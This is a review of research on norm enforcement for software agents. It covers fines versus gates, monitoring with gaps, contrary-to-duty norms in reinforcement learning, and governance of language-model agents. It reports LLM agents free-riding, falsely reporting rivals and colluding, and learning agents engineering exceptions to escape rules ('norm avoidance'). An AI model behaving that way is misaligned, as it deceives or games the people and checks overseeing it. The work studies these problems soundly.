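The guard's duty shows that one person's breach can create an obligation for another. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, give a programmed example:

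1. Alice has three seconds to achieve a goal.
2. If she fails and is not in an emergency, a sanction rule creates a fine.
3. Under a further condition, the fine triggers a norm that obliges Bob to apply it within two seconds.
4. If Bob fails, another rule calls for his removal from the system.

The emergency does not cancel Alice's duty, which the program still records as unfulfilled. It only prevents the fine, so it is an excuse rather than an exception.

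If every sanction depends on someone's duty to impose it, that duty needs a sanction of its own, and so on. The series can end only with a step the system carries out automatically, such as cutting off Bob's access. A design can therefore leave agents able to break the primary norm but regiment the final sanction.

### When does breaking the rule pay?

Suppose a ticket costs 3, the fine is 60, and a passenger who pays the fine does not also pay the fare. Let p be the probability that inspectors catch a passenger without a ticket. Evading the fare costs 60 × p per trip on average, so it is cheaper than buying a ticket when p is below 5%.

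Over 100 trips, an honest passenger pays 300. An evader whom the inspectors catch twice pays 120, and one whom they catch ten times pays 600. The two policies cost the same if the inspectors catch the evader on 5% of trips, and above that rate evasion costs more.

The break-even probability is the fare divided by the fine. Raising the fine to 300 would lower this probability to 1%, and the railway could then dismiss most of its inspectors. But Grossi and colleagues warn that sanctions can be too high as well as too low, because a severe sanction leaves nothing to deter further violations. For example, a passenger who already faces a ruinous fine for travelling one stop without a ticket has no reason to get off at the next.

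The calculation also assumes that passengers care only about money, but many people buy tickets even when nobody checks. Software agents may fit the assumption better. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) describe "norm-aware" agents that weigh their goals against norms and sanctions, and may choose to break a norm and accept the penalty. If such an agent cared only about money and knew that p was 4%, it would never buy a ticket.

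### Monitoring with gaps

Deterrence depends on detection, and most monitors see only part of what happens. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) shows how a monitor can sometimes infer the actions it did not observe. In the paper's example, three robots move between six offices, and no robot may move into an office that was occupied when the move began. Robot 1 is in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. Only some corridors have cameras.

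1. A camera records robot 1 moving from a to b. The other two robots both move into a, unseen.
2. A camera then records robot 3 leaving a. Robot 3 must therefore have entered a in the previous step, when robot 1 was still there, so it broke the rule.
3. From d, robot 2 could only have moved to a or e. Both were occupied, so it broke the rule whichever it chose.

A monitor that relies only on the recorded moves detects neither violation. Criado and Such compared the two methods in simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table shows the percentage of violations that each method detected. The last column covers cases in which the monitor can determine that a robot broke the rule but not which move broke it.

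| Corridors with cameras | Recorded moves only | With reconstruction: move identified | With reconstruction: breach known, move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 | 12 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 | 10 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 | 4 |

With cameras in 20% of corridors, reconstruction roughly doubles detection. It helps less when agents have more actions to choose from. In other simulations, with randomly generated actions and norms, it raised the share of violations detected from 53% to 98% with two possible actions, but only from 31% to 39% with 128.

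These averages can't simply replace p in the fare calculation, because the robots chose their moves at random, while someone who wants to avoid paying will look for the entrance that inspectors never visit. That person's risk could be zero even if the average detection rate is well above 5%. Deterrence depends on the risk on the evader's best route, which is a reason to move inspectors around unpredictably.

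Gaps also make violated obligations harder to detect than violated prohibitions. One sighting can prove that an agent did something forbidden, but proving that it failed to do something required means accounting for everything it did instead. In Criado and Such's system, the monitor therefore reports a violated obligation only if it has identified every agent's action. This makes CTD duties that depend on an omission, such as paying interest on a late payment, especially hard to trigger.

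Criado and Such also mention responding to gaps by adding monitors or by replacing the norm with an approximation that the existing monitors can check. Railways do the latter when they require passengers to carry a ticket, since an inspector can see a ticket but not a past payment. The drawback is that passengers who paid but lost their tickets also break the rule.

### The case for a gate

A gate prevents the loss instead of compensating for it. Prevention matters most when compensation is impossible, as when a program might delete the only copy of a hospital's records. A gate also works whatever the passenger's motives, even if an inspection would have been unlikely. Grossi and colleagues add that people often expect regimentation to make a system more predictable, and that policy makers favour it because agents make mistakes.

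The claim that regimentation needs no monitor is only partly true. The gate has to check tickets, but it does so at a single point, before the act, so nobody has to watch the platform afterwards.

Grossi and colleagues respond to the argument from mistakes by pointing out that policy makers also make mistakes, since they have to write norms without knowing what will happen. A gate enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. King's example is a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. At the station, a gate would stop a parent without a ticket from following a child who has run onto the platform. If the platform is open, the parent can fetch the child and explain afterwards.

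The designer can build exceptions into the ticket gate, for example by letting staff open it, but these cover only situations that someone has foreseen or that staff are there to judge. For other situations, a better design may be an emergency door that anyone can push open and that sounds an alarm. Ordinary passengers still need a ticket to pass the gate, while the door allows a breach but makes it easy to detect.

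### When regimented norms conflict

Regimentation is riskier when norms conflict. Suppose the station's street doors only let people in and its platform gates only open with a ticket. A passenger who loses their ticket between the doors and the gates can't reach the platform or leave the station.

Criado and Such's robot 2 is in a similar position. It can move only to a or e, and the rule forbids both. Moving is the only action in that example, so software that blocked forbidden moves would leave the robot unable to act. Deleting forbidden transitions can leave a state with no transitions, whereas seriality in SDL guarantees that every world has at least one ideal alternative.

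Under regulation, robot 2 breaks the rule and the monitor records the breach. Criado and Such point out that such records can reveal a badly designed norm. The records may also show that the agent put itself in a position where it had to break the rule, like a driver who chooses to overtake and can then only finish by speeding. The designer can use the record to investigate the breach, but can't determine from it alone who is to blame.

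One answer is to test a design before using it. Noriega and colleagues include two relevant conditions in their basic requirements for a regulated system: its norms do not conflict, and agents can, at least in principle, fulfil them together. In *On the Semantics*, Astefanoaei, Dastani and colleagues use a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours, to verify whether a system regiments or enforces its norms. A similar search could check for states with no way out, although a complete search of a large system may take too long.

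### Undoing a breach

Grossi and colleagues propose a method between prevention and punishment. The system lets an act go ahead, checks the result, and undoes the act if it violates a norm. For example, if a norm forbids throwing a six, the only way to prevent every six is to ban throwing the dice. Under their method, players may throw, and the system cancels any six. Databases handle conflicting updates in much the same way.

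A system can respond to a breach by reversing the act. This suits norms whose violation depends on how an act turns out, and it avoids the need to set the size of a fine. But it works only for acts that the system can reverse, such as a transfer between two accounts at the same bank, and not for a completed train journey or the disclosure of a confidential message to a stranger.

### Changing norms while the system runs

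Dell'Anna and colleagues would let a running system revise norms that turn out badly. They call a revision a relaxation if the new norms rule out strictly fewer paths than the old ones, and a strengthening if the new norms rule out strictly more.

In one of their examples, a 10-kilometre road has a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of 10,000 euros. The designer also wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so every driver who obeys the limit defeats the designer's purpose. They consider several changes:

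- **Raise the limit to 20 km/h.** The trip then takes 30 minutes.
- **Apply the limit only in heavy traffic.** This helps when the road is clear, but an obedient driver in heavy traffic still takes 40 minutes.
- **Apply the limit only to the first half of the road.** A driver spends 20 minutes there and has 15 for the rest, which requires an average of 20 km/h.
- **Cut the fine to 5 euros.** The same paths still violate the norm, but more drivers will choose them.

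Raising the limit seems clearly better than cutting the fine. A small fine achieves the designer's aim only when drivers ignore the rule. Drivers who obey it still take too long and may conclude that the limit is not serious.

Their proposed system records whether agents obeyed each norm and whether the system met its objectives, then uses these records to decide on revisions. Regulation has an advantage here because it allows breaches that the system can learn from. If the cars' software had made it impossible to exceed 15 km/h, there would have been no records of faster trips, and so no evidence that speeding served the objective. The proposal is preliminary, however. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume perfect monitors and report no experiments, and drivers would also need to find out about each change in time to follow it.

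### Who should enforce the norms?

Yan and colleagues distinguish enforcement by an institution, by other agents, and by the agent itself. Each can use either regimentation or regulation. For example, many agents are designed to regiment their own behavior by filtering out any action that would violate a norm.

An institution can apply the same standard to everyone, but Yan and colleagues consider a central authority impractical in large, widely distributed systems. They prefer to have agents supervise each other. In the process they adopt, agents detect regulated acts, evaluate them, carry out sanctions, check whether the sanctions work and, if necessary, revise the norms. Criado and Such object that this leaves the programmers of the individual agents to implement monitoring and enforcement, and in an open system there is no guarantee that they all will.

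Enforcing norms also burdens the enforcer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studies this with language models that play a game in which they can contribute to a common pool. In each round, a model chooses between a group whose members can sanction each other and a group without sanctions. Imposing a sanction uses up some of the enforcer's resources, so each member would prefer the others to do it. The study reports that reasoning models became free-riders. A designer should probably not expect such models to give up resources voluntarily to enforce norms.

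Peers may also report each other dishonestly. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents compete for a limited total reward and can report one another for breaking norms such as a ban on toxic posts. The simplest version always removes a reported agent, which then earns nothing more. This gives agents an incentive to report innocent rivals, since removing one leaves more of the reward for the others. The paper then explores more robust mechanisms. One safeguard is to check reports before acting on them, but that again requires a trusted institution.

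Self-enforcement takes few resources and needs no outside monitor. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives Constitutional AI as a modern example, in which a language model uses a written set of principles to correct itself. The weakness of self-enforcement is that the agent judges its own conduct.

### Institutions for language-model agents

Long before language models, researchers developed "electronic institutions" for software agents, in which intermediary software admits the agents, tracks their roles and applies sanctions. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues (2009) designed a programming language with separate mechanisms for monitoring, regimenting and sanctioning.

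Several papers from 2026 apply the same ideas to language models. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between regimentation and enforcement as an architectural decision for agents that help run buildings. Existing software checks a building's design against the regulations once, before construction, but agents that make decisions every day need continuous checks.

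*Institutional AI* (2026) studies collusion between firms run by language models that repeatedly decide how much to produce. It compares markets with no governance, with a written constitution, and with a public set of rules backed by an institution. Collusion is a natural case for regulation because each output decision may be legitimate on its own, and only the pattern over time reveals the collusion. A gate that examined one decision at a time could easily miss that pattern.

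Another paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), sets out a general framework. It likens training a model to behave well to giving it a norm without a sanction, which the model may override under pressure. The institution adds an "or else" by specifying how to detect violations and what happens next. According to the paper, these mechanisms work the same way for language models and simple rule-based programs.

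That may be true of the machinery but not of its effects. A gate stops any agent that cannot get around it, including agents that don't care about fines and so would not be deterred by them. Many human passengers also buy tickets because of moral commitments and concern for their reputation. The framework leaves out these motives, so it has to rely more on formal sanctions.

*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly asserted, or at best formally proved, that institutional guarantees do not depend on agents' internal workings. The paper tests this claim by replacing the model that controls the agents. In its simulated world, the institution decides whether an attempted act takes effect, much as an illegal move in chess does not count as a move.

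The paper contrasts its own result with GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a common resource. In GovSim, outcomes collapsed when weaker models took over, and the environment did not enforce any of the outcomes it scored. The contrast supports building guarantees into the environment where possible. But the paper's result comes from a world in which the institution controls what counts as an act, and by Noriega and colleagues' test such a world is unusually easy to regiment. An agent that can send emails or spend money acts partly outside any institution's control, so the designer still needs norms for what to do after a breach.

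## How do learning agents handle norms that conflict or have been broken?

If an institution cannot fully control what an agent does, the agent has to take norms into account when it chooses. Many such agents learn how to act through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. Over many trials, it estimates the total reward each action leads to in each situation. It uses these estimates to form a policy, which selects an action for every situation, usually the one with the highest estimate.

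Subtracting reward whenever a learning agent breaks a norm can teach it a simple ban, but CTD norms are harder to teach this way. Suppose a gardening robot ought not to drive over a flower bed, and ought to rake the soil if it does. The designer subtracts 5 from the robot's reward for driving over the bed and adds 5 back for raking. The robot then gets the same reward whether it stays off the bed or drives over it and rakes. If the shortcut saves time worth 1, and raking itself doesn't reduce the reward, the robot will take the shortcut every time.

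Dropping the refund creates a different problem, because a robot that has already crossed the bed gains nothing by raking. The designer needs two penalties, one for crossing and one for crossing without raking:

| What the robot does | Penalty with refund | One penalty for crossing | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays off the bed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses and rakes | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Crosses and does not rake | −5 | −5 | −10 |

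Only the last column puts the three outcomes in the right order. Even there, the robot will break the rule if the saving outweighs the penalty. A robot that saves 6 by crossing will cross and rake, just as a fare dodger travels without a ticket when the expected fine is low enough.

### A supervisor that filters actions

One way to avoid setting prices is to leave the rewards alone and check each action before the agent takes it. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, describe a "normative supervisor" that does this, which they had introduced a year earlier. At each move, it works as follows:

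1. It translates the current state into facts and the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic (DDL). Some of the rules say what counts as what. For example, if moving north would mean eating a ghost, a ban on eating ghosts also forbids moving north.
2. A theorem prover derives which of the available actions are obligatory or forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent's policy chooses the best of the rest.
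4. If no action complies, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. It supposes in turn that each action is obligatory, counts the rules that then apply, and subtracts the rules that this supposition defeats. The policy chooses among the actions with the highest score.

When at least one action complies, this is regimentation, because the agent cannot select a forbidden action. Step 4 applies when regimentation would leave the agent with no available action.

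Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, eats food pellets for points and avoids two ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers trained an agent, which learned to eat ghosts, and then imposed various norms on it. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games.

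| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and stay away from power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts reduced the score but barely affected the share of games won. Pac-Man still ate a ghost about once in 23 games. The researchers proved that the ban leaves him no compliant move in only two kinds of position: when he is between two scared ghosts in a passage, or at a dead end with one scared ghost blocking the way out.

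The rule in the last row was meant to prevent those positions, since ghosts become scared only after Pac-Man eats a power pellet. It prevented them, but Pac-Man lost most of its games, partly because the policy had not learned about the rule. The policy kept recommending a forbidden move, the supervisor kept removing it, and the next best option was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived.

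They also added a CTD norm, under which Pac-Man must stand still if it eats a ghost, and applied it to one recorded position in which every move risked eating a ghost. Moving east or west would have broken both norms, while stopping would have broken only the ban on eating ghosts, so the supervisor recommended stopping. This is the right answer, but a single position is little evidence of how reliable the method is.

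In another variant, the first breach lifted the ban for the rest of the game, and breaches rose from 43 to 55 per 1,000 games. The researchers attribute the increase to the agent learning to enter positions where a breach was unavoidable, because it collected more rewards from ghosts after a breach. The increase could easily be due to chance, but the explanation is plausible, since a norm that gives violators new permissions rewards them for the violation.

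### Learning to avoid breaches

Because the supervisor checks only the next move, it can let an agent get into trouble that a little planning would have avoided. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that follows a one-way street to a private road. By the time the supervisor intervenes, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally. It would have taken another route if it had considered the norms when planning.

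Neufeld's first solution, from 2022, made compliance a second learning objective. The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future task reward and one of future breaches. It receives a penalty of 1 for each step on which it breaks any norm. The agent keeps the actions with the lowest estimate of future breaches, then chooses the one among them with the highest estimate of task reward. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the agent never trades compliance for reward.

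This solved the planning problem but not the CTD problem. In one test, a merchant collects wood and ore and takes them to a market. Bandits attack in certain dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, hand over the goods or try to escape. There are two norms:

- The merchant must not enter a dangerous area.
- If bandits attack in a dangerous area, the merchant must negotiate, and handing over the goods counts as negotiating.

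The map forces the merchant through one dangerous area, but it can avoid a second. The trained agent avoided the second area, as it should, but fought in the first. It was already breaking the first norm by being there, so the penalty was 1 whether it fought or negotiated, and fighting let it keep its goods. When there is only one penalty, the robot that crosses the flower bed does not rake for the same reason.

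Neufeld's 2024 paper adds violation counting. The agent now chooses in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the best long-term estimate for compliance.
2. Of these, keep the ones that break the fewest norms now.
3. Of these, choose the one with the most task reward.

Fighting breaks two norms and handing over the goods breaks one, so the merchant now hands them over. On another map, avoiding the second dangerous area would have forced the merchant through two more later, so it entered the second area and broke the norm once instead of twice. Actualism would excuse a breach because of the merchant's own bad character, but here no later choice could have prevented the other two breaches if the merchant had avoided the second area.

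The paper also changes what counts as a violation. The original supervisor recognised a breach only if it could prove that the action itself was forbidden, which causes trouble when there are two ways to fulfil a duty. Suppose that singing to the bandits also counts as negotiating. A natural translation makes both singing and handing over the goods obligatory, and since the merchant can do only one at a time, each duty forbids the other action. Under the new definition, a violation occurs when the logic can prove that something ought to be the case but cannot prove that it is, so either way of negotiating fulfils the duty.

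Violation counting has two weaknesses. First, step 1 counts the moves on which the agent breaks a norm, regardless of how many norms it breaks on each, so a CTD norm matters only when two actions have the same long-term estimate. If negotiating kept the merchant in the dangerous area for an extra turn, the agent would fight. Second, all violations count equally, so one assault is no worse than one parking offence. Neufeld suggests weighting violations as future work, but that would mean choosing numbers again.

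Running a theorem prover at every step also made training slow. To avoid this, Neufeld calculated in advance the number of violations for every relevant combination of facts and actions and stored the results in a table. This cut training time by more than 99% in the merchant world, but the table doubles in size with each new fact that the norms mention.

### Penalties for breaches, not rewards for compliance

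DDL cannot express deadlines, such as a duty to reach the market by sunset. Linear temporal logic can, because its formulas describe whole sequences of states, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". But CTD norms can become redundant in it. "The merchant is never in a dangerous area" logically implies "whenever bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous area, it hands over its goods", because no such attack happens if the first requirement holds. If a designer combines both requirements into one formula, the second adds nothing. Chisholm's C3 became redundant in the same way when logicians wrote it as O(not g → not t).

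*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts an existing technique, the restraining bolt, by giving each norm its own formula and penalty. The original technique rewards the agent for satisfying a formula, which works badly for conditional norms. An agent complies with "do not take wood from a tree" whenever it is nowhere near a tree, so it earns a reward for every step it spends doing nothing.

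They illustrate the problem with a small map. The merchant starts in a dangerous area and earns 50 for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each item it sells. It also receives a reward r for each step on which it complies with the ban on taking wood. Future rewards lose 10% of their value with each step. There are three policies to compare:

- **Obey:** extract only ore and take it to the market.
- **Disobey:** extract both wood and ore and sell them.
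- **Stall:** stay in the dangerous area and make 15 failed attempts to escape, collecting r each time.

Obeying is worth more than disobeying only if the reward r is above 103, and worth more than stalling only if r is below 60. No reward meets both conditions, so the agent will either break the norm or neglect its task.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalise violations and do not reward compliance. A small automaton detects each kind of violation by tracking which stage a sequence of events has reached. When a violation occurs, the agent receives a fixed penalty and the automaton resets. Without the reset, the merchant would have faced no further penalty for entering the second dangerous area after its first, unavoidable breach.

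The merchant's two norms carry penalties of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack there. The trained agent handed over its goods in the first area and avoided the second. Obeying the contrary-to-duty norm means losing the goods, and a small penalty might not outweigh that loss, so the larger penalty does not mean that norm is more important.

The method also covers exceptions and deadlines. In one test, a merchant agent received a penalty of 100 for taking wood, but got the 100 back if it had no wood yet. The agent took wood exactly once. In another test, the penalty for failing to reach the market by sunset was 50, and the agent chose a shorter, less profitable route.

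The refund for an exception has the same form as the refund that made the gardening robot indifferent, and in both cases the total is zero. A total of zero is correct for an exception but not for a repaired breach. So the agent's total reward can differ between exceptions and violations only if the designer reserves refunds for exceptions and enforces repairs with separate penalties.

### Why strict priority keeps a car in the garage

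The penalties of 5 and 120 came from trial and error. A 2025 method by the same three researchers calculated the smallest penalties that would enforce a strict ranking of norms, but it needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small world.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler argued in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026) that a strict ranking is also a bad idea when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions, which it can do with certainty only by staying in the garage. Under strict priority, lower norms and the passenger's wishes matter only when two policies are exactly equal on the highest norm, so the car never leaves the garage.

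Their solution is to train neural networks with penalties for each norm, as in the restraining bolt method, and use a search program to try different penalties. They compare the resulting policies by an overall score. For each norm, they calculate how close the policy comes to perfect compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply this by a weight. The weight is b for a norm of the first rank, b² for the second rank, and so on, with higher ranks for more important norms. They then add the agent's score at its task, also scaled so that the maximum is 1.

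The number b controls how strict the ranking is. Suppose that two policies do equally well at the task and comply with two norms to these degrees:

| Policy | Compliance with the more important norm | Compliance with the less important norm | Total if b = 10 | Total if b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | 0.50 | 104 | 9,950 |
| Y | 0.98 | 0.80 | 106 | 9,880 |

With b at 10, Y ranks higher, because a large gain on the lesser norm outweighs a small loss on the greater one. With b above 30, X ranks higher. As b grows, the ranking approaches strict priority. This method lets several minor duties add up, whereas Horty's rule for when one default defeats another compares rules in pairs. But someone still has to choose b, and it is hard to see what would justify 10 as the exchange rate between collisions and late arrivals.

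Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10 and tested the method on a smaller Pac-Man maze, with norms that conflict:

- **Eat one early:** Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- **Eat none:** Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. This norm is less important than the first.
- **Pause:** if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must stop for one turn.

At best, an agent eats exactly one ghost and then pauses, which breaks the second norm once and never breaks the others. The table shows the average number of breaches per game for agents trained with PPO, one of the two learning algorithms in the study. Each row averages 20 separately trained agents over 10,000 games each.

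| Norms in training | Breaches of "eat one early" | Breaches of "eat none" | Breaches of "pause" | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
| The first two | 0.04 | 1.03 | not tested | 82% |
| All three | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% |

These results are close to ideal, and they show an agent fulfilling a CTD norm after a more important norm required it to break a lesser ban. That ban still carries its penalty and triggers the pause, unlike a defeated ban in a DDL chain. This treatment of the ban is closer to Ross's view of broken promises.

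However, the results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Agents trained on the first two norms with DQN, the other algorithm, broke the more important norm in 41% of games and won only 18%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the search had chosen the penalties for PPO, but it shows that penalties that work for one learner may fail for another.

The researchers also varied b in a version of the game where Pac-Man may eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. As b rose, breaches of the more important norm fell slightly and breaches of the lesser one increased greatly, which supports their case against strict priority. Agents trained on images of the game instead of a list of its features learned single norms well, but training failed for the conflicting ones. The penalty for not eating a ghost arrives only when the score reaches 100, and the agents had trouble connecting it to their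 earlier choices.

On the simple ban, the method did better than two earlier ones that rely on planning with answer set programming. Its PPO agents ate 0.005 ghosts per game, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for the earlier methods. Neither earlier method handles duties with deadlines, so the comparison does not cover the conflicting norms.

### Learning the norms themselves

In all of these experiments, someone had already written and ranked the norms. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, designed an agent that learns them from feedback, in the form of Horty's default rules. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walk on the bridge, and some fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent rescues them. It learns as follows:

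1. A person falls in, but the agent has no rule about this and continues with its delivery.
2. A "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, tells the agent that it had a reason to rescue the person.
3. The agent adds a default rule that if someone is in the water, it ought to rescue them.
4. If this rule later conflicts with another, such as the rule against pushing people off the bridge, further feedback teaches the agent which has priority.

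The agent handles bans and tasks differently. A filter can enforce the ban on pushing people by blocking individual moves. A rescue takes a series of moves, so a separately trained neural network carries it out.

This example has no explicit CTD norm, but its rule about rescues can serve as one. The rule covers anyone in the water, regardless of how they got there, so an agent that pushes someone in would still know what to do next. A rule that applies regardless of fault would not cover apologies, because only the person who did wrong owes one.

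In first experiments, the agent learned its rules from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. Dargasz considers the results promising, including when compared with an alternative that builds moral norms into the rewards, but raises the concern that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. Another limitation is that the judge in these experiments was a program with fixed rules. A group of people would sometimes disagree or change their minds, and the agent's rules would then depend on whose feedback it received.

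The judge's values also matter a great deal. Dargasz suggests that an agent would arguably be justified in pushing one person off the bridge to rescue another if it had learned that rescues take priority. Many people would find this appalling. The agent could explain which rule it followed, which most learned policies don't allow, but that explanation would justify the push only if the rule were a good one.

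*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) assumes that stakeholders may disagree. A supervisor, Jiminy Cricket, advises the learning agent, Pinocchio, which optimizes only for reward. The supervisor represents several parties, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, who can each offer arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. These arguments can defeat one another. For example, a medical emergency might defeat a ban on speeding, and children on the road might reinstate it. The supervisor works out which arguments survive, and the agent learns from its verdict. Writing all the arguments by hand would be laborious, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from the advisers' decisions.

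While building this system, Alcaraz found that an agent may learn to bring about the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. Alcaraz called this problem norm avoidance, and it affects other learning agents too. Suppose that a taxi may stop on a busy road only if a passenger feels sick. An agent that gains by stopping could learn to drive so roughly that passengers feel sick. It never breaks the rule, so a system that counts violations would count none. Distinguishing exceptions from violations does not help, because the exception is genuine. The system would also have to consider who caused the exception and why. The thesis proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance and leaves formal guarantees for future work.

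### What the proofs guarantee

Several of these methods come with mathematical proofs, but the guarantees are limited. Neufeld and colleagues proved that any action the original supervisor classifies as compliant breaks none of the norms it has been given, according to its description of the current state. That description can be out of date a moment later. In one early test, Pac-Man and a blue ghost moved at the same time into a cell with a power pellet. The game made the ghost scared before deciding who ate whom, so Pac-Man ate the ghost even though the supervisor had correctly classified the move as compliant.

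Neufeld proved that the policy with violation counting minimises the expected number of steps on which the agent breaks a norm, with later steps counting for less. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate. This is reasonable in a small world where the agent can try every action in every state many times, but a neural network's estimates are only approximate.

The proof for restraining bolts shows that adding the automata does not change which policy is best, given the rewards and penalties. It does not guarantee that this policy obeys the norms, because the best policy will break the norms if the penalties are too low.

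The 2026 search method is not guaranteed to find the best penalties. In one Pac-Man test with DQN, an alternative set of penalties led to fewer breaches of both norms than the set the search selected. The method's low breach rates were measured in one maze, with at most three norms at a time. The agents also received correct information about whether a ghost had been eaten and which colour it was. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise such facts from images would make mistakes, and would then penalise the agent for breaches that never happened or miss real ones.

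## How are robots and vehicles given norms with exceptions?

The Pac-Man agents always had correct information about whether they had eaten a ghost. A robot has to use its sensors to work out where things are before it can tell which norms apply, and a self-driving car has to do this under laws written for human drivers.

### Proving that an action is permissible

In an early proposal, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006), people choose an ethical code and write it in a deontic logic that a computer can process. A robot then performs an action only after proving that the code permits it. If the software cannot determine whether an action is permitted, the robot stops and consults a person.

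Bringsjord and colleagues give an example with two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to provide organs for five other people. The other could delay a patient's expensive pain medication to save the hospital money. They wrote four candidate codes in a version of Horty's logic of what agents ought to do. Only the code that rules out both acts provably leads to the best outcome, in which both patients get their treatment. However, the proof assumes that the robots fulfil their most stringent obligations, so it tests the code but does not show that a robot will obey it.

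They also acknowledged that people who work with robots will sometimes neglect their duties, and that the method did not specify what a robot should do then. They illustrated the problem with Chisholm's puzzle, recast as a story about a surgeon who ought to operate but does not. In 2006 they were still trying to mechanise a logic that could handle such cases.

### A robot arm under eleven rules

Twenty years later, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, used DDL, which has both exceptions and chains of substitute duties, to constrain a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, from one of the outer cells to the opposite one. The direct route crosses the centre, which is normally off limits. A coloured sign can change the rules during a run. There are eleven rules, and their main effects are as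 follows:

- The cube must not be in the centre.
- If the sign is yellow, the cube must go to a yellow check-in cell.
- When the cube reaches that cell, the sign turns green, or red if the cube has already been in the centre.
- If the sign is green, the cube may enter the centre.
- If the cube is in the centre without permission, it must leave.

The last rule is the second part of a chain, "not in the centre ⊗ leave the centre", and the permission under a green sign defeats the whole chain. The structure is the same as in the cottage example. A cube in the centre under a green sign is an exception and has no duty to leave. Without permission, the cube is in breach, and leaving fulfils the second duty but does not erase the breach, because the sign will still turn red at the check-in cell.

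A red sign stops the arm indirectly. It triggers a rule that requires the cube to be in the centre, which contradicts the ban. Neither rule is stronger, so entering and staying out are both permitted, and another rule forbids movement whenever both are permitted. This double permission is deliberate, unlike the ambulance's in the park example, but an auditor would find "if the sign is red, do not move" easier to follow.

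The arm sees the grid through a camera. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. A trained model predicts the result of each push that the arm might make.
2. Other trained components, called probes, turn the predictions into facts, such as which cell the cube will be in.
3. A DDL reasoner applies the rules to these facts.
4. The planner compares sequences of up to three pushes and chooses one. The arm makes the first push, and the process starts again.

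Waldner and colleagues tested three agents, which differ only in how they treat a push that they predict will be illegal. The "realistic" agent ignores the law. The "social" agent discards the push. The "deviant" agent adds a penalty equal to half the width of a cell, so it breaks the law when the push would bring the cube closer to its goal by more than that distance. Each agent did 400 runs, with 50 variations on each of eight tasks.

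The social agent kept every part of the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. But it reached its goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the realistic agent and 95.8% for the deviant one. Much of this shortfall comes from the red sign, because a cube that clips the centre on its way to the check-in cell cannot move again.

The social agent also used the exception. When it could have moved the cube into the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time under the ban and 53.5% of the time when a green sign lifted the ban. Applying the rules took about 17 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

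### A rule that puts the robot in breach

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues changed the law partway through each run. At the third time step, they turned the sign white and added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell when the sign is white. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre at that moment. In 112 of these, it had entered under a green sign, so the change made a permitted position forbidden.

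The duty to leave the centre then applied, and in 114 of the 152 runs the cube was in a legal cell by the next time step. The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs. Bringsjord and colleagues' method could not help a robot in this position, because the robot was already somewhere it was not permitted to be.

The logic treats all 152 cubes alike, although most of them entered their cells legally. This does no harm when the only consequence is a duty to leave, since a cube in a forbidden cell should leave however it got there. If the chain had ended in a fine, the rules would have had to distinguish cubes whose permission had expired from cubes that never had permission.

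### Acting on wrong facts

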